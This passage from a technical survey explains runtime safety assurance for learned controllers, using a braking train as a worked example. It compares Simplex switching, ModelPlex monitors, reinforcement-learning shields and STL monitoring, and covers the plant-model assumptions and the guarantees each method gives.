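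An online calculation must finish before the next command is due. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* adjusts the precision of this calculation to the time left. The shortest running time it could guarantee on an Infineon microprocessor was 32.9 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the train but too slow for a balancing machine that needs a new command every few milliseconds.

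### Checking the state or the command

As with the train's invariant, testing only the current state is not enough, because a single command can carry the plant out of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues list three remedies: shrinking the region by the most the state can change in one cycle, simulating the plant for one cycle with the proposed command, and, for plants whose behavior is uncertain, computing all the states the command could lead to.

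A switch based on the shrunken region depends only on the state, so it has to allow for the worst possible command. For the train, this is full acceleration, which at 10 m/s moves the stopping point forward by 22 m. The baseline therefore takes over as soon as the train is past 53 m at this speed, even if the network would have slowed it down.

So far the train could only accelerate or brake fully. To see the difference between the two kinds of switch, add a third command, gentle braking at 1 m/s². At 60 m and 10 m/s, one second of gentle braking takes the train to 69.5 m and 9 m/s, from where it needs 20.25 m to stop. It can still stop at 89.75 m, so a switch that looks at the command lets it through. If the network keeps asking for gentle braking, the decisions are:

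| State | Stopping point after 1 s of gentle braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m, 10 m/s | 89.75 m | allow |
| 69.5 m, 9 m/s | 94 m | allow |
| 78 m, 8 m/s | 97.75 m | allow |
| 85.5 m, 7 m/s | 101 m | switch to the baseline |

The baseline then brakes fully and stops the train at 97.75 m. With the state-based switch, the baseline would have taken over three seconds earlier, at 60 m, and stopped the train at 85 m, even though the network's three commands were all safe. The controller monitor that ModelPlex derives from a dL proof also checks the command, and it can serve as the decision module if the envelope includes gentle braking.

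Some implementations check only the current state, without shrinking the region or predicting the next state. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system for a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep an attached rod upright. Their decision module checks whether the current state is inside a Lyapunov ellipsoid. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the ellipsoid and even out of the true recoverable region. They left out the prediction because processor time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and such a case never occurred in their experiments. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but without a proof, safety depends on a margin that nobody has measured exactly.

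### Switching back

In the original design, an advanced controller that made an unrecoverable choice stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This is safe, but a single mistake can end the mission. Switching back automatically causes chattering, or repeated switching between the two controllers, which also made the filtered train's ride unpleasant.

Suppose the train must not exceed 10 m/s, and its network always commands acceleration. If the decision module returns control as soon as the network's next command is acceptable, the train accelerates from 8 to 10 m/s, brakes back to 8 and accelerates again, switching between the two every second. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the network gets control back only at 4 m/s, the train brakes for three seconds and accelerates for three. It switches less often,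 but its average speed falls from 9 to 7 m/s.

Nesti and colleagues scale their Lyapunov function so that the edge of the ellipsoid has the value 1, and return control to the network only when the value drops below 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment. Phan and colleagues base switching on distance for a simulated rover that drives among obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the baseline takes over if the next step would bring the rover closer than 0.41 m to an obstacle. The network gets control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps.

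Their second rule is to simulate the network for some time ahead and return control to it only if no new switch would follow. For the train with the speed limit and a ten-second simulation, the network would never regain control, because it would reach 10 m/s within five seconds and command further acceleration. The baseline would bring the train to a halt and keep it there. Neither rule affects safety, since the decision module still checks every command after the return, but no rule for switching back can make up for a network that keeps making the same mistake.

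### Retraining the network while the baseline drives

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, therefore corrects the network while the baseline controller drives. The network continues to propose commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led one step later, and a reinforcement learning program uses the prediction to update the network. Commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region receive a large penalty.

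Penalising the network's own rejected commands is one way to handle them in training, a problem that shields also raise. Phan and colleagues compared it with training only on the safe commands that replaced the rejected ones, using two learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum. They then tested the networks from 1,000 starting states without a baseline controller. Every run of the networks trained only on the replacements ended in an unrecoverable command, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. The networks trained with penalties never produced one. A network trained only on corrected commands doesn't learn which of its own commands are bad.

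Their first large test, in 2019, was the rover. It had 32 distance sensors and had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the baseline took over in 456, and it was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update of the network. They then tested the network alone, from the same 1,000 starting points each time:

| Updates during operation | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target |
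|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations in which the network had failed, helped more than continuing the original training for another three million samples. However, the obstacles were in the same places throughout. The final network also made an unrecoverable choice in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the baseline.

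The second test was an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline can only turn off the pump. It can't remove insulin already delivered, so the recoverable region has to account for the insulin still acting in the body. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the first network. The baseline had to step in during 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone on 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. Retraining and testing used the same linear model of the patient.

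### Proofs made during operation

All these designs need a baseline that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that advance verification with checks at runtime, so even the baseline can be a neural network. The machine always stores a sequence of commands that a previous check has found safe.

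For the train at 60 m and 10 m/s, the stored sequence could be "brake for five seconds", which ends with the train standing at 85 m. If the network proposes gentle braking, the baseline proposes what to do afterwards, such as braking fully until the train stops. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, which ends at 89.75 m, then carries out the gentle braking and stores the rest. If the network proposes acceleration, every continuation ends past 100 m, so the decision module rejects the sequence and carries out the first command of the stored one. A poor baseline makes such rejections more frequent but can't cause an accident, provided the simulation is right and the stored sequence ends in a state that stays safe. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe and applied it to coordinating several robots and to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The neural networks occasionally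 output unsafe commands in these applications, but no collisions followed.

The adaptive Simplex design of Maderbacher and colleagues, first published in 2023, starts from a verified baseline with a small recoverable region and enlarges that region during use. It also handles requirements with deadlines, which they call bounded liveness. In one example, whenever the water in a tank falls below 0.12 m, it has to rise to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. As in shield synthesis, an automaton tracks the time left, so the recoverable region contains only states from which the baseline can still meet the deadline.

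In a simple example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial analysis covers −1 to 2. The enlargement then works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command that would lead to 4. A reachability analysis shows that the baseline can return from 4 into the known region, so the region grows to include 4.
2. The advanced controller proposes going on to 6. From there the baseline would let the value rise past 8, so the proof fails.
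3. A repair program searches for a short sequence of commands that leads from 6 back into the known region. It finds "down, down" and adds this to the baseline's instructions. The region now extends to 6, and one more repair extends it to 8.

For the water tanks, Maderbacher and colleagues tested an advanced controller that never opened the inflow. The baseline controller took over at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline. Another advanced controller kept the inflow high, and control then alternated rapidly between it and the baseline with the tanks nearly full. Giving the advanced controller as much time as possible made this chattering worse.

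They also simulated a car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The car had to stay on the track, and whenever it touched the edge strips, it had to leave them within 2 time units. The number of new proofs fell after the first lap and levelled off at about 40 per lap. Each proof covered the state that prompted it plus an extra margin. Over 15,000 cycles, the smallest margin led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 baseline interventions, and the largest led to 803 successful proofs and 268 interventions. The largest margin led to more interventions because proofs about larger sets fail more often.

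On a desktop computer, an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds and a proof less than a second. Repairing the baseline over ten laps took 4 hours for the Spielberg track and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in simulation before the car drives. When a proof takes too long, the baseline can take over, and the system can use the proof's result the next time the situation arises.

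### Learned controllers on real machines

Nesti and colleagues used a physical pendulum, with a neural network of 769 parameters, trained in simulation, as the advanced controller. The network ran under Linux, while the baseline controller and the decision module ran on a separate, isolated part of the same chip. The decision module also switched to the baseline when the network's output was late. When somebody pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the baseline took over and stabilized it. Evaluating the Lyapunov function took less than half a microsecond.

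They used a similar design, with no model of the plant, for a small rover in a corridor. A laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest obstacles. As the distance shrank, the decision module limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could go on. The rover stopped in time when driving towards a wall at almost 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds.

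Nesti and colleagues set the distances by experiment. In the narrow corridor, using the front distances at the sides would have triggered constant false stops, so they chose smaller side distances, relying on the network never commanding more than 1 m/s. Simplex is supposed to make such assumptions about the network unnecessary. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more and the decision module had to slow it several times, but it reached its goal.

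Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used a verified region on a real delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The region from which a baseline can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate region for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per baseline on a laptop. The robot combines the regions that apply to the path ahead. The researchers used two baselines, a slow one with a larger region and a fast one that recovers sooner. The network stays in control as long as at least one baseline could recover.

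In simulations that matched the model exactly, the advanced controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. Checking one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of the path in all 1,000 runs of each set-up. When a baseline controller took over, the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path in the set-up with two baselines, and 0.41 and 0.39 m in the set-ups with one, so the second baseline gave the advanced controller only a little more room.

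On the real robot, one cycle was far from enough. Adding up the trials for three curvatures and three choices of baseline gives:

| Cycles checked ahead | Baseline interventions | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The model left out wheel slip, the limits on how fast the robot can accelerate and the delay before its motors respond. Looking further ahead makes the baseline take over earlier, which compensates for these effects without modeling them. All three violations at 10 cycles occurred with two baselines. In the trial that Jäger and colleagues examine in detail, the robot had switched directly to the faster baseline during a recovery.

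They then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, follow a path on an outdoor test track, checking 12 cycles ahead. In three runs, excluding interventions at the start and end of the path, the baseline controller took control three times, for at most 1.05 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.41 m from the path. The checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds in the earlier trials, out of a 50-millisecond cycle.

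The proof about the region holds for the model, but the choice of 12 cycles came from trials on the robot. Three runs with few interventions are weak evidence that this margin would be enough on another surface or with a heavier load. A physical fault can also change the plant so much that the original baseline no longer works, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex*.

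## What each method assumes about the plant

A fault is an extreme case of a plant not matching its model. The delivery robot's brakes and motors worked, but its recoverable region was wrong on the real floor because the model left out wheel slip. Any check that predicts the plant's behavior depends on a model, and the four methods make different assumptions about the real plant.

### What has to be true of the real train

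A dL proof covers all runs of Ctrl and Plant, so it applies to a real train if those runs include everything the train does. Mitsch and Platzer express this as a requirement that the states the real system can reach be among those the model can reach. The train may do only some of what the model allows, for example by deciding every half second when T is one second, but a decision after 1.5 seconds breaks the assumption.

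The proof leaves A, B and T as symbols, but the monitor needs numbers for them, and the real brakes have to match the number for B. The equation v′ = −B also excludes a train with better brakes, although that train would be safer. The inequality v′ ≤ −B covers trains that brake at B or harder, but it changes the model and needs its own proof.

A shield needs a finite model that lists every state the real train could reach one cycle after an action. A probabilistic shield also needs probabilities that do not understate the risk. Where data are too scarce to estimate them, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a worst-case model without probabilities. The labels on the states must also be correct. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

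Simplex needs a plant model good enough to compute the states from which the baseline controller can recover. If the model makes recovery look harder than it is, Simplex only switches to the baseline sooner than necessary, but if it makes recovery look easier, Simplex may switch too late to prevent an accident.

Plain STL monitoring assumes nothing about the plant. If the sensors are right, "always x ≤ 100" gives the correct verdict for any train on any track. Monitoring x + v²/2B ≤ 100 instead adds the assumption that the train can brake at a rate of at least B. Predictive STL monitoring uses recorded journeys instead of equations, and the probability it reports is valid only if the current journey comes from the same distribution as the calibration journeys.

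### A slope that the model leaves out

Suppose the track is level up to 75 m and then falls by about one metre in every 50. On the slope, gravity reduces the train's braking from 2 m/s² to 1.8 m/s². The train reaches 75 m at 10 m/s.

According to the model, the train needs 25 m to stop and will come to rest at exactly 100 m. The controller monitor, the shield and the Simplex decision module all approve braking, and each would replace any other command with it. The train actually needs 10²/3.6 = 27.8 m and stops 2.8 m past the limit.

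| Seconds of braking | Expected on level track | Actual | Stopping point calculated with 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 m, 10 m/s | 75 m, 10 m/s | 100.0 m |
| 1 | 84 m, 8 m/s | 84.1 m, 8.2 m/s | 100.9 m |
| 2 | 91 m, 6 m/s | 91.4 m, 6.4 m/s | 101.6 m |
| 3 | 96 m, 4 m/s | 96.9 m, 4.6 m/s | 102.2 m |
| 4 | 99 m, 2 m/s | 100.6 m, 2.8 m/s | 102.6 m |

The model monitor raises an alarm after one second, because the measured state doesn't match the 84 m and 8 m/s its equations give. The alarm can't save the train, since the fallback is full braking and the train is already braking fully.

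The STL monitor for "always x ≤ 100" reports the violation after 3.8 seconds, when the train passes the limit at 3.2 m/s. A predictive monitor calibrated on level track would predict that the train stops in time, and its safety allowance would not include the extra 2.8 m.

A shield on the grid of whole metres and even speeds can detect the problem later than the model monitor does. If the software rounds each measurement to the nearest state, the train appears to be at (84, 8) after one second and (91, 6) after two, as the model predicts. After three seconds it appears at (97, 4), a losing state. No action is safe by then, so the shield needs a separate rule for such cases. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available.

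Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove when a fallback can make up for a violation. It can always make up for a bad command, because it replaces the command before it takes effect. For a deviation in the plant, they prove only that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had taken over at the start of the cycle in which the deviation occurred and the plant had followed the model from then on. On the slope, the fallback was in control from the start, but the plant kept deviating.

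Detection does help if the fallback can brake harder than the rate used in the proof. Suppose the train also has an emergency brake, not included in the proof, that slows it at 2.5 m/s² on level track and 2.3 m/s² on the slope. If the alarm after the first second triggers this brake, the train stops at 98.7 m.

The other remedy is to prove safety for the weaker brakes. The proof leaves A and B as symbols, so a train that is always on this slope needs no new proof, only the values A = 2.2 and B = 1.8 in the monitor. At 10 m/s it then has to brake by 72.2 m, and it may start another second of acceleration only up to 47.6 m, compared with 53 m before. To cover every slope up to this one, the engineer has to replace the equation for the acceleration with a range and prove the model again, and the train then drives as if it were always on the steepest slope.

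### Do the other methods take the model for granted?

In 2016, Mitsch and Platzer argued that other methods derive monitors and switching conditions from models without checking whether the model fits the current run. They wrote that some of these, including the original Simplex design, assume the system follows the model perfectly. Their 2018 paper extends the criticism to shields, which at the time used discrete models that left out continuous motion, and to STL robustness, which tolerates a bounded disturbance but can't detect slow sensor drift.

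There is good evidence that this matters. The delivery robot left its path for this reason, and even a highway simulator failed to match its specification. But shields and Simplex have answers to the criticism.

Shields treat the environment as an opponent, as in the demonstration with two drones. They protect against any behaviour the model includes, even if nobody expects it, but not against behaviour the model omits.

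The list can also be hard to extend. To include the slope, the model needs a successor state for a train that slows from 10 to 8.2 m/s, but the train's grid has only even speeds, so a cautious model has to round 8.2 up to 10. The opponent can then cancel the effect of every braking command, which puts every moving train in a losing state. A grid with steps of 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s represents the slope properly, except in the last cycle before the train stops, but it has about 101,000 states instead of 1,111.

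Simplex designs that calculate reachable states can include a bounded disturbance, which Feng and colleagues describe as the usual way to represent uncertainty in such calculations. If the acceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to 0.2 m/s², a train that starts braking at 75 m while travelling at 10 m/s will be between 83.9 and 84.1 m after one second, travelling at 7.8 to 8.2 m/s. In the worst case it needs 27.8 m to stop, so the decision module makes it start braking by the 72.2 m point. A dL proof that assumes weaker brakes gives the same answer, but neither method covers a slope of one in 30, which would reduce braking by 0.33 m/s² and exceed the bound.

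Neither answer tests during the journey whether the assumption is true. The criticism is therefore right about detection, but it is less convincing about prevention, because ModelPlex also needs a bound to guarantee safety. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no controller can guarantee safety if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model between two measurements. Without a known bound, their monitors still detect deviations at each measurement, and the fallback then reduces the danger as well as it can, without a guarantee. Even the prediction monitor, which includes a bound, predicts only one cycle ahead, while a slope can last for many.

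The two kinds of protection work well together because a worst-case bound leaves room for expected deviations and a model monitor detects when the bound is wrong. An engineer can add a model monitor to a Simplex system. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model if the monitor raises alarms frequently.

### When the measurements are noisy

With exact equations in the model monitor, a position sensor that is off by a centimetre would make the fallback brake the train for no reason, even on level track. This is why Mitsch and Platzer include the expected errors in the model. In the water tank, the measured level x̂ may be off by up to u, the real inflow may exceed the commanded one by a factor of up to d, and the clock may run slow by a fraction of up to c. The largest inflow the envelope allows changes from (m − x)/ε to

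(m − x̂ − u)(1 − c)/(dε).

With 0.2 litres of room and a decision every 2 seconds, the old limit was 0.1 litres per second. If u is 0.05, d is 1.1 and c is 0.05, the new limit is 0.065.

The monitor derived from such a model checks whether some disturbance within the limits could have produced the measurements. For a train whose brakes may deliver anything from 1.8 to 2.2 m/s², readings of 84.1 m and 8.2 m/s pass, because a braking rate of 1.8 gives both. The monitor requires a single rate to fit the whole cycle, which makes it slightly too strict. If the brakes deliver 1.8 for the first half second and 2.2 for the next, the train reaches 84.05 m at 8 m/s. No constant rate gives both values, so the monitor raises an alarm although the brakes stayed within their limits.

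Sensor errors cause another difficulty because the true value is never available for comparison. The 2018 paper assumes that every reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. The proof, made in advance, must show that the invariant holds for every true value within Δ of the reading and that each control cycle preserves this. The monitor only has to find possible true values, one within Δ of each of two successive readings, that the model's motion connects. Together, these two conditions imply that the invariant holds for the real state.

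Suppose the train's speed sensor can be off by 0.15 m/s, and consider the speed alone. The train brakes on the slope, and the readings happen to be exactly right:

1. The first reading is 10 m/s, so the true speed is between 9.85 and 10.15. After one second of braking at 2 m/s², the model gives 7.85 to 8.15.
2. The second reading is 8.2, so the true speed is between 8.05 and 8.35. The two ranges overlap, and the monitor accepts the pair.
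3. The monitor now starts again from the second reading. The model gives 6.05 to 6.35, and the third reading, 6.4, allows 6.25 to 6.55. These ranges overlap too.

The slope reduces the expected slowing by 0.2 m/s each second, but sensor error alone can make two successive readings differ by 0.3 m/s, so the monitor never detects the slope. Over n cycles, the true value can drift from the model by up to 2Δ(n + 1), which is 3.3 m/s after ten cycles with this sensor.

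The train is still safe if its controller meets the proof's condition, because that condition is strict enough to leave room for the slope. The invariant has to hold despite a new sensor error in every cycle, so this train's controller must act roughly as if its brakes delivered only 1.7 m/s².

A second monitor in the same paper stores the range of true values that fits all the readings so far and narrows it with each new one. In step 2, only speeds between 8.05 and 8.15 fit both readings. One more second of braking gives 6.05 to 6.15, which does not overlap with the 6.25 to 6.55 that the third reading allows, so this monitor detects the slope after two seconds. The narrower range also lets the controller leave a smaller margin, and the monitor stores only the two ends of the range.

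Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the difference with an aircraft that measures the constant speed of another aircraft approaching it. The true speed is 0.5, and the sensor can be off by up to 0.1. The monitor that compares pairs of consecutive readings accepts readings that drift away from the true speed for two steps, and raises an alarm only when one reading differs from the previous one by more than 0.2. The monitor that uses the history detects the drift itself.

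They then derived monitors for models from earlier projects. The train control monitor grew from 74 operators to 206 when they added sensor uncertainty. The monitor for a ground robot had 10,980 operators and took about 32 minutes to derive, partly because the attempt to simplify it timed out. They tested the smaller monitors in simulation, with 100 runs of 50 cycles each. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every cycle correctly. With uncertain sensors, the train's monitor never passed a cycle that it should have flagged, and it raised false alarms in about 2% of the cycles that fitted the model. The water tank's monitor raised false alarms in about 7% of the cycles that fitted the model, and about 6% of the cycles it passed did not fit the model.

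All of this requires sensors that stay within Δ. The paper leaves broken sensors to separate software that combines several sensors and removes outliers.

Shields face the same difficulty when the state is only partly visible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that computing good strategies for such models is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm. A cautious shield can instead forbid some actions that are safe. For example, if the train is moving at 10 m/s and could be anywhere between 52 and 54 m, the shield would forbid acceleration, because accelerating is unsafe beyond 53 m. Researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples.

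### Choosing among several models

A worst-case model makes the train brake early on every track. The train could drive faster if its safety check started with this model and relaxed as the train learned more about the track. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) do this by giving the learning agent a finite family of plausible models, from which it discards each one that its observations contradict.

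For the train, the family could contain three models, with braking at 2, 1.9 and 1.8 m/s², each with its own proof and monitor. While all three are possible, all three monitors must accept a command, so at 10 m/s the train has to start braking by the 72.2 m mark. If it brakes once on level track and slows by 2 m/s in one second, the two models with weaker braking are wrong and the limit moves to 75 m. The train is safe from the first cycle because it relies on a more favourable model only after ruling out the others.

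This works only if one of the three models is right. If the brakes deliver 1.85 m/s², exact measurements rule out all three. Noise makes it harder to rule out any of them, because a speed reading of 8.1 m/s after one second fits a rate of 1.9 but could also come from either of the others. The slope that starts at 75 m causes a more dangerous failure if each model has a constant braking rate, because measurements on the level track rule out 1.8 just before the train reaches the slope, where 1.8 is the correct rate.

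### Learning the slope while driving

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with a single dL model that contains unknown quantities. The proof covers every value of the unknowns within some bounds, and the bounds are parameters of the control envelope. As the train gathers measurements, software tightens the bounds and the envelope permits more actions. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, so learning can't leave the train without a safe action.

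In the simplest example, the true acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The slope is the case θ = 1 and φ = 0.2. If θ is known to be 1 but φ is known only to be at most 0.5, the brakes are sure to deliver at least 1.5 m/s², and a train moving at 10 m/s has to start braking by the 66.7 m mark. Once measurements show that φ is at most 0.25, it can wait until the 71.4 m mark.

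A real slope varies along the track, so their second train has an unknown function f(x), the acceleration that gravity adds at position x. The model assumes two things about it: f never exceeds a known maximum F, and it changes by at most k per metre. A measurement at one place therefore says something about nearby places. If the train measured ω at position xᵢ with an error η, then

f(x) ≤ ω + k·|x − xᵢ| + η.

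The error is unknown, but its distribution is assumed to be known. If it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it exceeds 5.2σ with a probability of only one in ten million. Using 5.2σ for η therefore gives a bound that fails that rarely. When σ is large, the train can average several measurements, which shrinks the noise but brings in measurements from further away. Suppose σ is 0.05 m/s², k is 0.001 m/s² per metre and the train takes a measurement every 10 m:

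| Measurements averaged | Allowance for noise | Allowance for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.087 | 0.04 | 0.127 |
| 25 | 0.052 | 0.12 | 0.172 |

Nine measurements are the best of these three choices. If they average 0.2, the slope adds at most 0.327 m/s² at the train's current position. The calculation must also cover the track ahead. If F is 0.5, f can grow by at most 0.033 over the 33.3 m within which the train can stop from 10 m/s, even on the steepest permitted slope. The brakes are therefore sure to deliver 1.64 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance to 30.5 m. The train can wait until 69.5 m to brake, but would have to brake by 66.7 m if only the maximum slope were known.

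If the software could look at all the measurements and keep the one that shows the gentlest slope, it would often keep one whose error made the slope look gentler than it is. Feng and colleagues therefore require it to choose which measurements to average, and with what weights, without access to their values. It also can't reuse a measurement in a later cycle, because earlier measurements influence where the train goes next, and choosing among them by position could bring back the same bias. Each new statistical bound uses up part of the total failure probability that the operator accepts. Once none is left, the bounds stop improving, but the train can keep driving with the ones it has.

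A neural network can learn when to use the budget because the timing affects only performance. A bad decision wastes part of the budget but can't exceed it.

The human work is writing the model and proving it. The tool turns each shield into a list of statements to prove in KeYmaera X. The four case studies produced 32 statements, and 27 of them needed little or no help from a person. An experienced user could prove each of the remaining five in under an hour.

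### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the approach in four simulations:

- In the first, a train carries goods up and down a hill. It stays on the same track throughout and learns the slope as it trains.
- In the second, a train faces a new track in every episode and has to learn how to spend its safety budget. The researchers ran it once on irregular tracks with accurate sensors and once on smoother tracks with noisier ones.
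- In the third, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge across a river at night. The unknown here is the position of the bridge, which belongs to the safety condition, while the plant itself is known.
- In the fourth, an aircraft meets another that either follows the ACAS X collision-avoidance rules or may do anything. It has to find out which.

The experiment compared an agent without a shield, one with an adaptive shield and one whose shield never updated its bounds. The table gives the average reward after training and, for the unshielded agent, the number of crashes. All figures are averages over three training runs.

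| Case study | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train, smoother tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

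Neither kind of shielded agent ever crashed, in training or in testing. The adaptive shield earned more reward than the fixed one in every environment, and the difference was largest at the river, where the robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The unshielded trains earned slightly more reward than the shielded ones, partly by taking risks that the shield rules out.

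Small batches worked better for averaging measurements on irregular tracks, and large batches worked better on smoother tracks with noisy sensors. The learned strategies matched the best fixed rule in both settings. The shield never took more than 15% of the training time, and most of that went into the statistics.

The simulators satisfied the shields' assumptions by construction, so the absence of crashes shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. The assumptions are weaker than that of a fixed braking rate, but a railway would still have to know how steep its tracks get, how quickly the slope changes and how its sensors err before relying on the shield.

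Such assumptions are harder to see in some other adaptive methods. One common approach represents the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at new points from its value at measured ones. The model's mathematical form includes assumptions about how quickly the function can vary, and Feng and colleagues argue that these are nearly impossible to validate by experiment. A surveyor can at least measure the limit that Feng and colleagues place on k. If the survey misses a dip in the track, f can rise faster than k allows, and a train that has just estimated the track to be nearly level will brake too late.

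## What each guarantee covers

Even if the survey has missed nothing, the brakes achieve the braking rate the model assumes and the sensors read correctly, the four methods guarantee different things. Writing each guarantee as "if ..., then ..." makes the differences easiest to see.

### The guarantees as theorems

Mitsch and Platzer prove one theorem for each kind of ModelPlex monitor. For the train, the theorems are:

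- Model monitor: if the dL proof is complete, the train departs in a state that satisfies Init, and every two successive measurements pass the monitor, then x ≤ e and the invariant both hold at the latest measurement.
- Controller monitor: if the invariant holds now and a command passes the monitor, then the control envelope allows the command and the invariant still holds as the command takes effect. The safety proof then covers the coming cycle, provided the train moves as modelled.
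- Prediction monitor: if the invariant holds now and a command passes the monitor, then the invariant holds at every moment until the next decision, for every motion within the stated distance of the model.

The controller monitor's guarantee applies only if the invariant already holds. A train at 80 m travelling at 14 m/s needs 49 m to stop. The envelope allows braking in any state, so the monitor accepts full braking in every cycle, and the train stops at 129 m without a rejected command. The model monitor covers this case because its theorem establishes the invariant for the current state.

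Plain STL monitoring guarantees a correct verdict on the recorded signal if the signal itself is correct. The verdict doesn't cover the next action, so after the bad command at 60 m the monitor correctly reports that "always x ≤ 100" has not failed yet. Mitsch and Platzer call their method runtime validation to distinguish it from ordinary runtime verification, because it carries a proof made in advance over to the current run, while runtime verification checks a property without such a proof. Predictive STL monitors cover the future, but only with a probability that comes from recorded journeys.

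A shield without probabilities gives the broadest guarantee. If every step of the real plant is a step of the finite model and the agent starts in the winning region, the requirement holds forever, whatever the agent chooses. A probabilistic shield guarantees that after each allowed action the agent could continue in a way that keeps the risk within the next h steps at or below ε, but the agent may not continue that way.

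With Simplex, if the baseline takes over while the plant is in the recoverable region, the plant stays safe for as long as the baseline is in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a 2025 paper, assigns safety to the baseline and the decision module, and only performance to the advanced controller. Even if the baseline is perfect, an error in the decision module can break the guarantee by making the baseline take over too late.

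### Risks that add up

A limit on the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of the whole run. In the four-decision example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allowed risks of 10% each combine to 34%. With twenty such decisions, the combined risk would be 88%.

The limit can also become impossible to meet during a run, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For the train whose brakes fail in 1% of cycles, a shield with a threshold of 1% allows acceleration at 41 m and 10 m/s, which takes the train to 52 m and 12 m/s. If the brakes then fail once, the train is at 64 m, still at 12 m/s, and has to brake successfully six times in a row. Even the best action then carries a risk of 5.9%, so no action meets the threshold and the shield needs a separate fallback rule.

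*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that limit the total risk instead. The paper's "optimistic" shield adds up the risk the agent has taken so far. In the four-decision example, it allows the risky action once, at a risk of 10%. A second risky action would bring the total to 19%, so the shield blocks it. This works if the agent doesn't choose at random, because the run can then continue without a disaster in only one way.

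With more branches, no shield can both enforce a risk limit and leave alone every agent that already meets it. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a harmless action and one that certainly causes a disaster, and the total risk may be at most 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, whichever room it is, while an agent that would choose it in both always causes a disaster. A shield that never interferes with agents of the first kind must allow the disastrous action in each room, so it cannot stop an agent of the second kind.

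When an agent in room 1 asks for the disastrous action, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in room 2. If it allows the action in both rooms, some agents fail every time. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some agent already within it.

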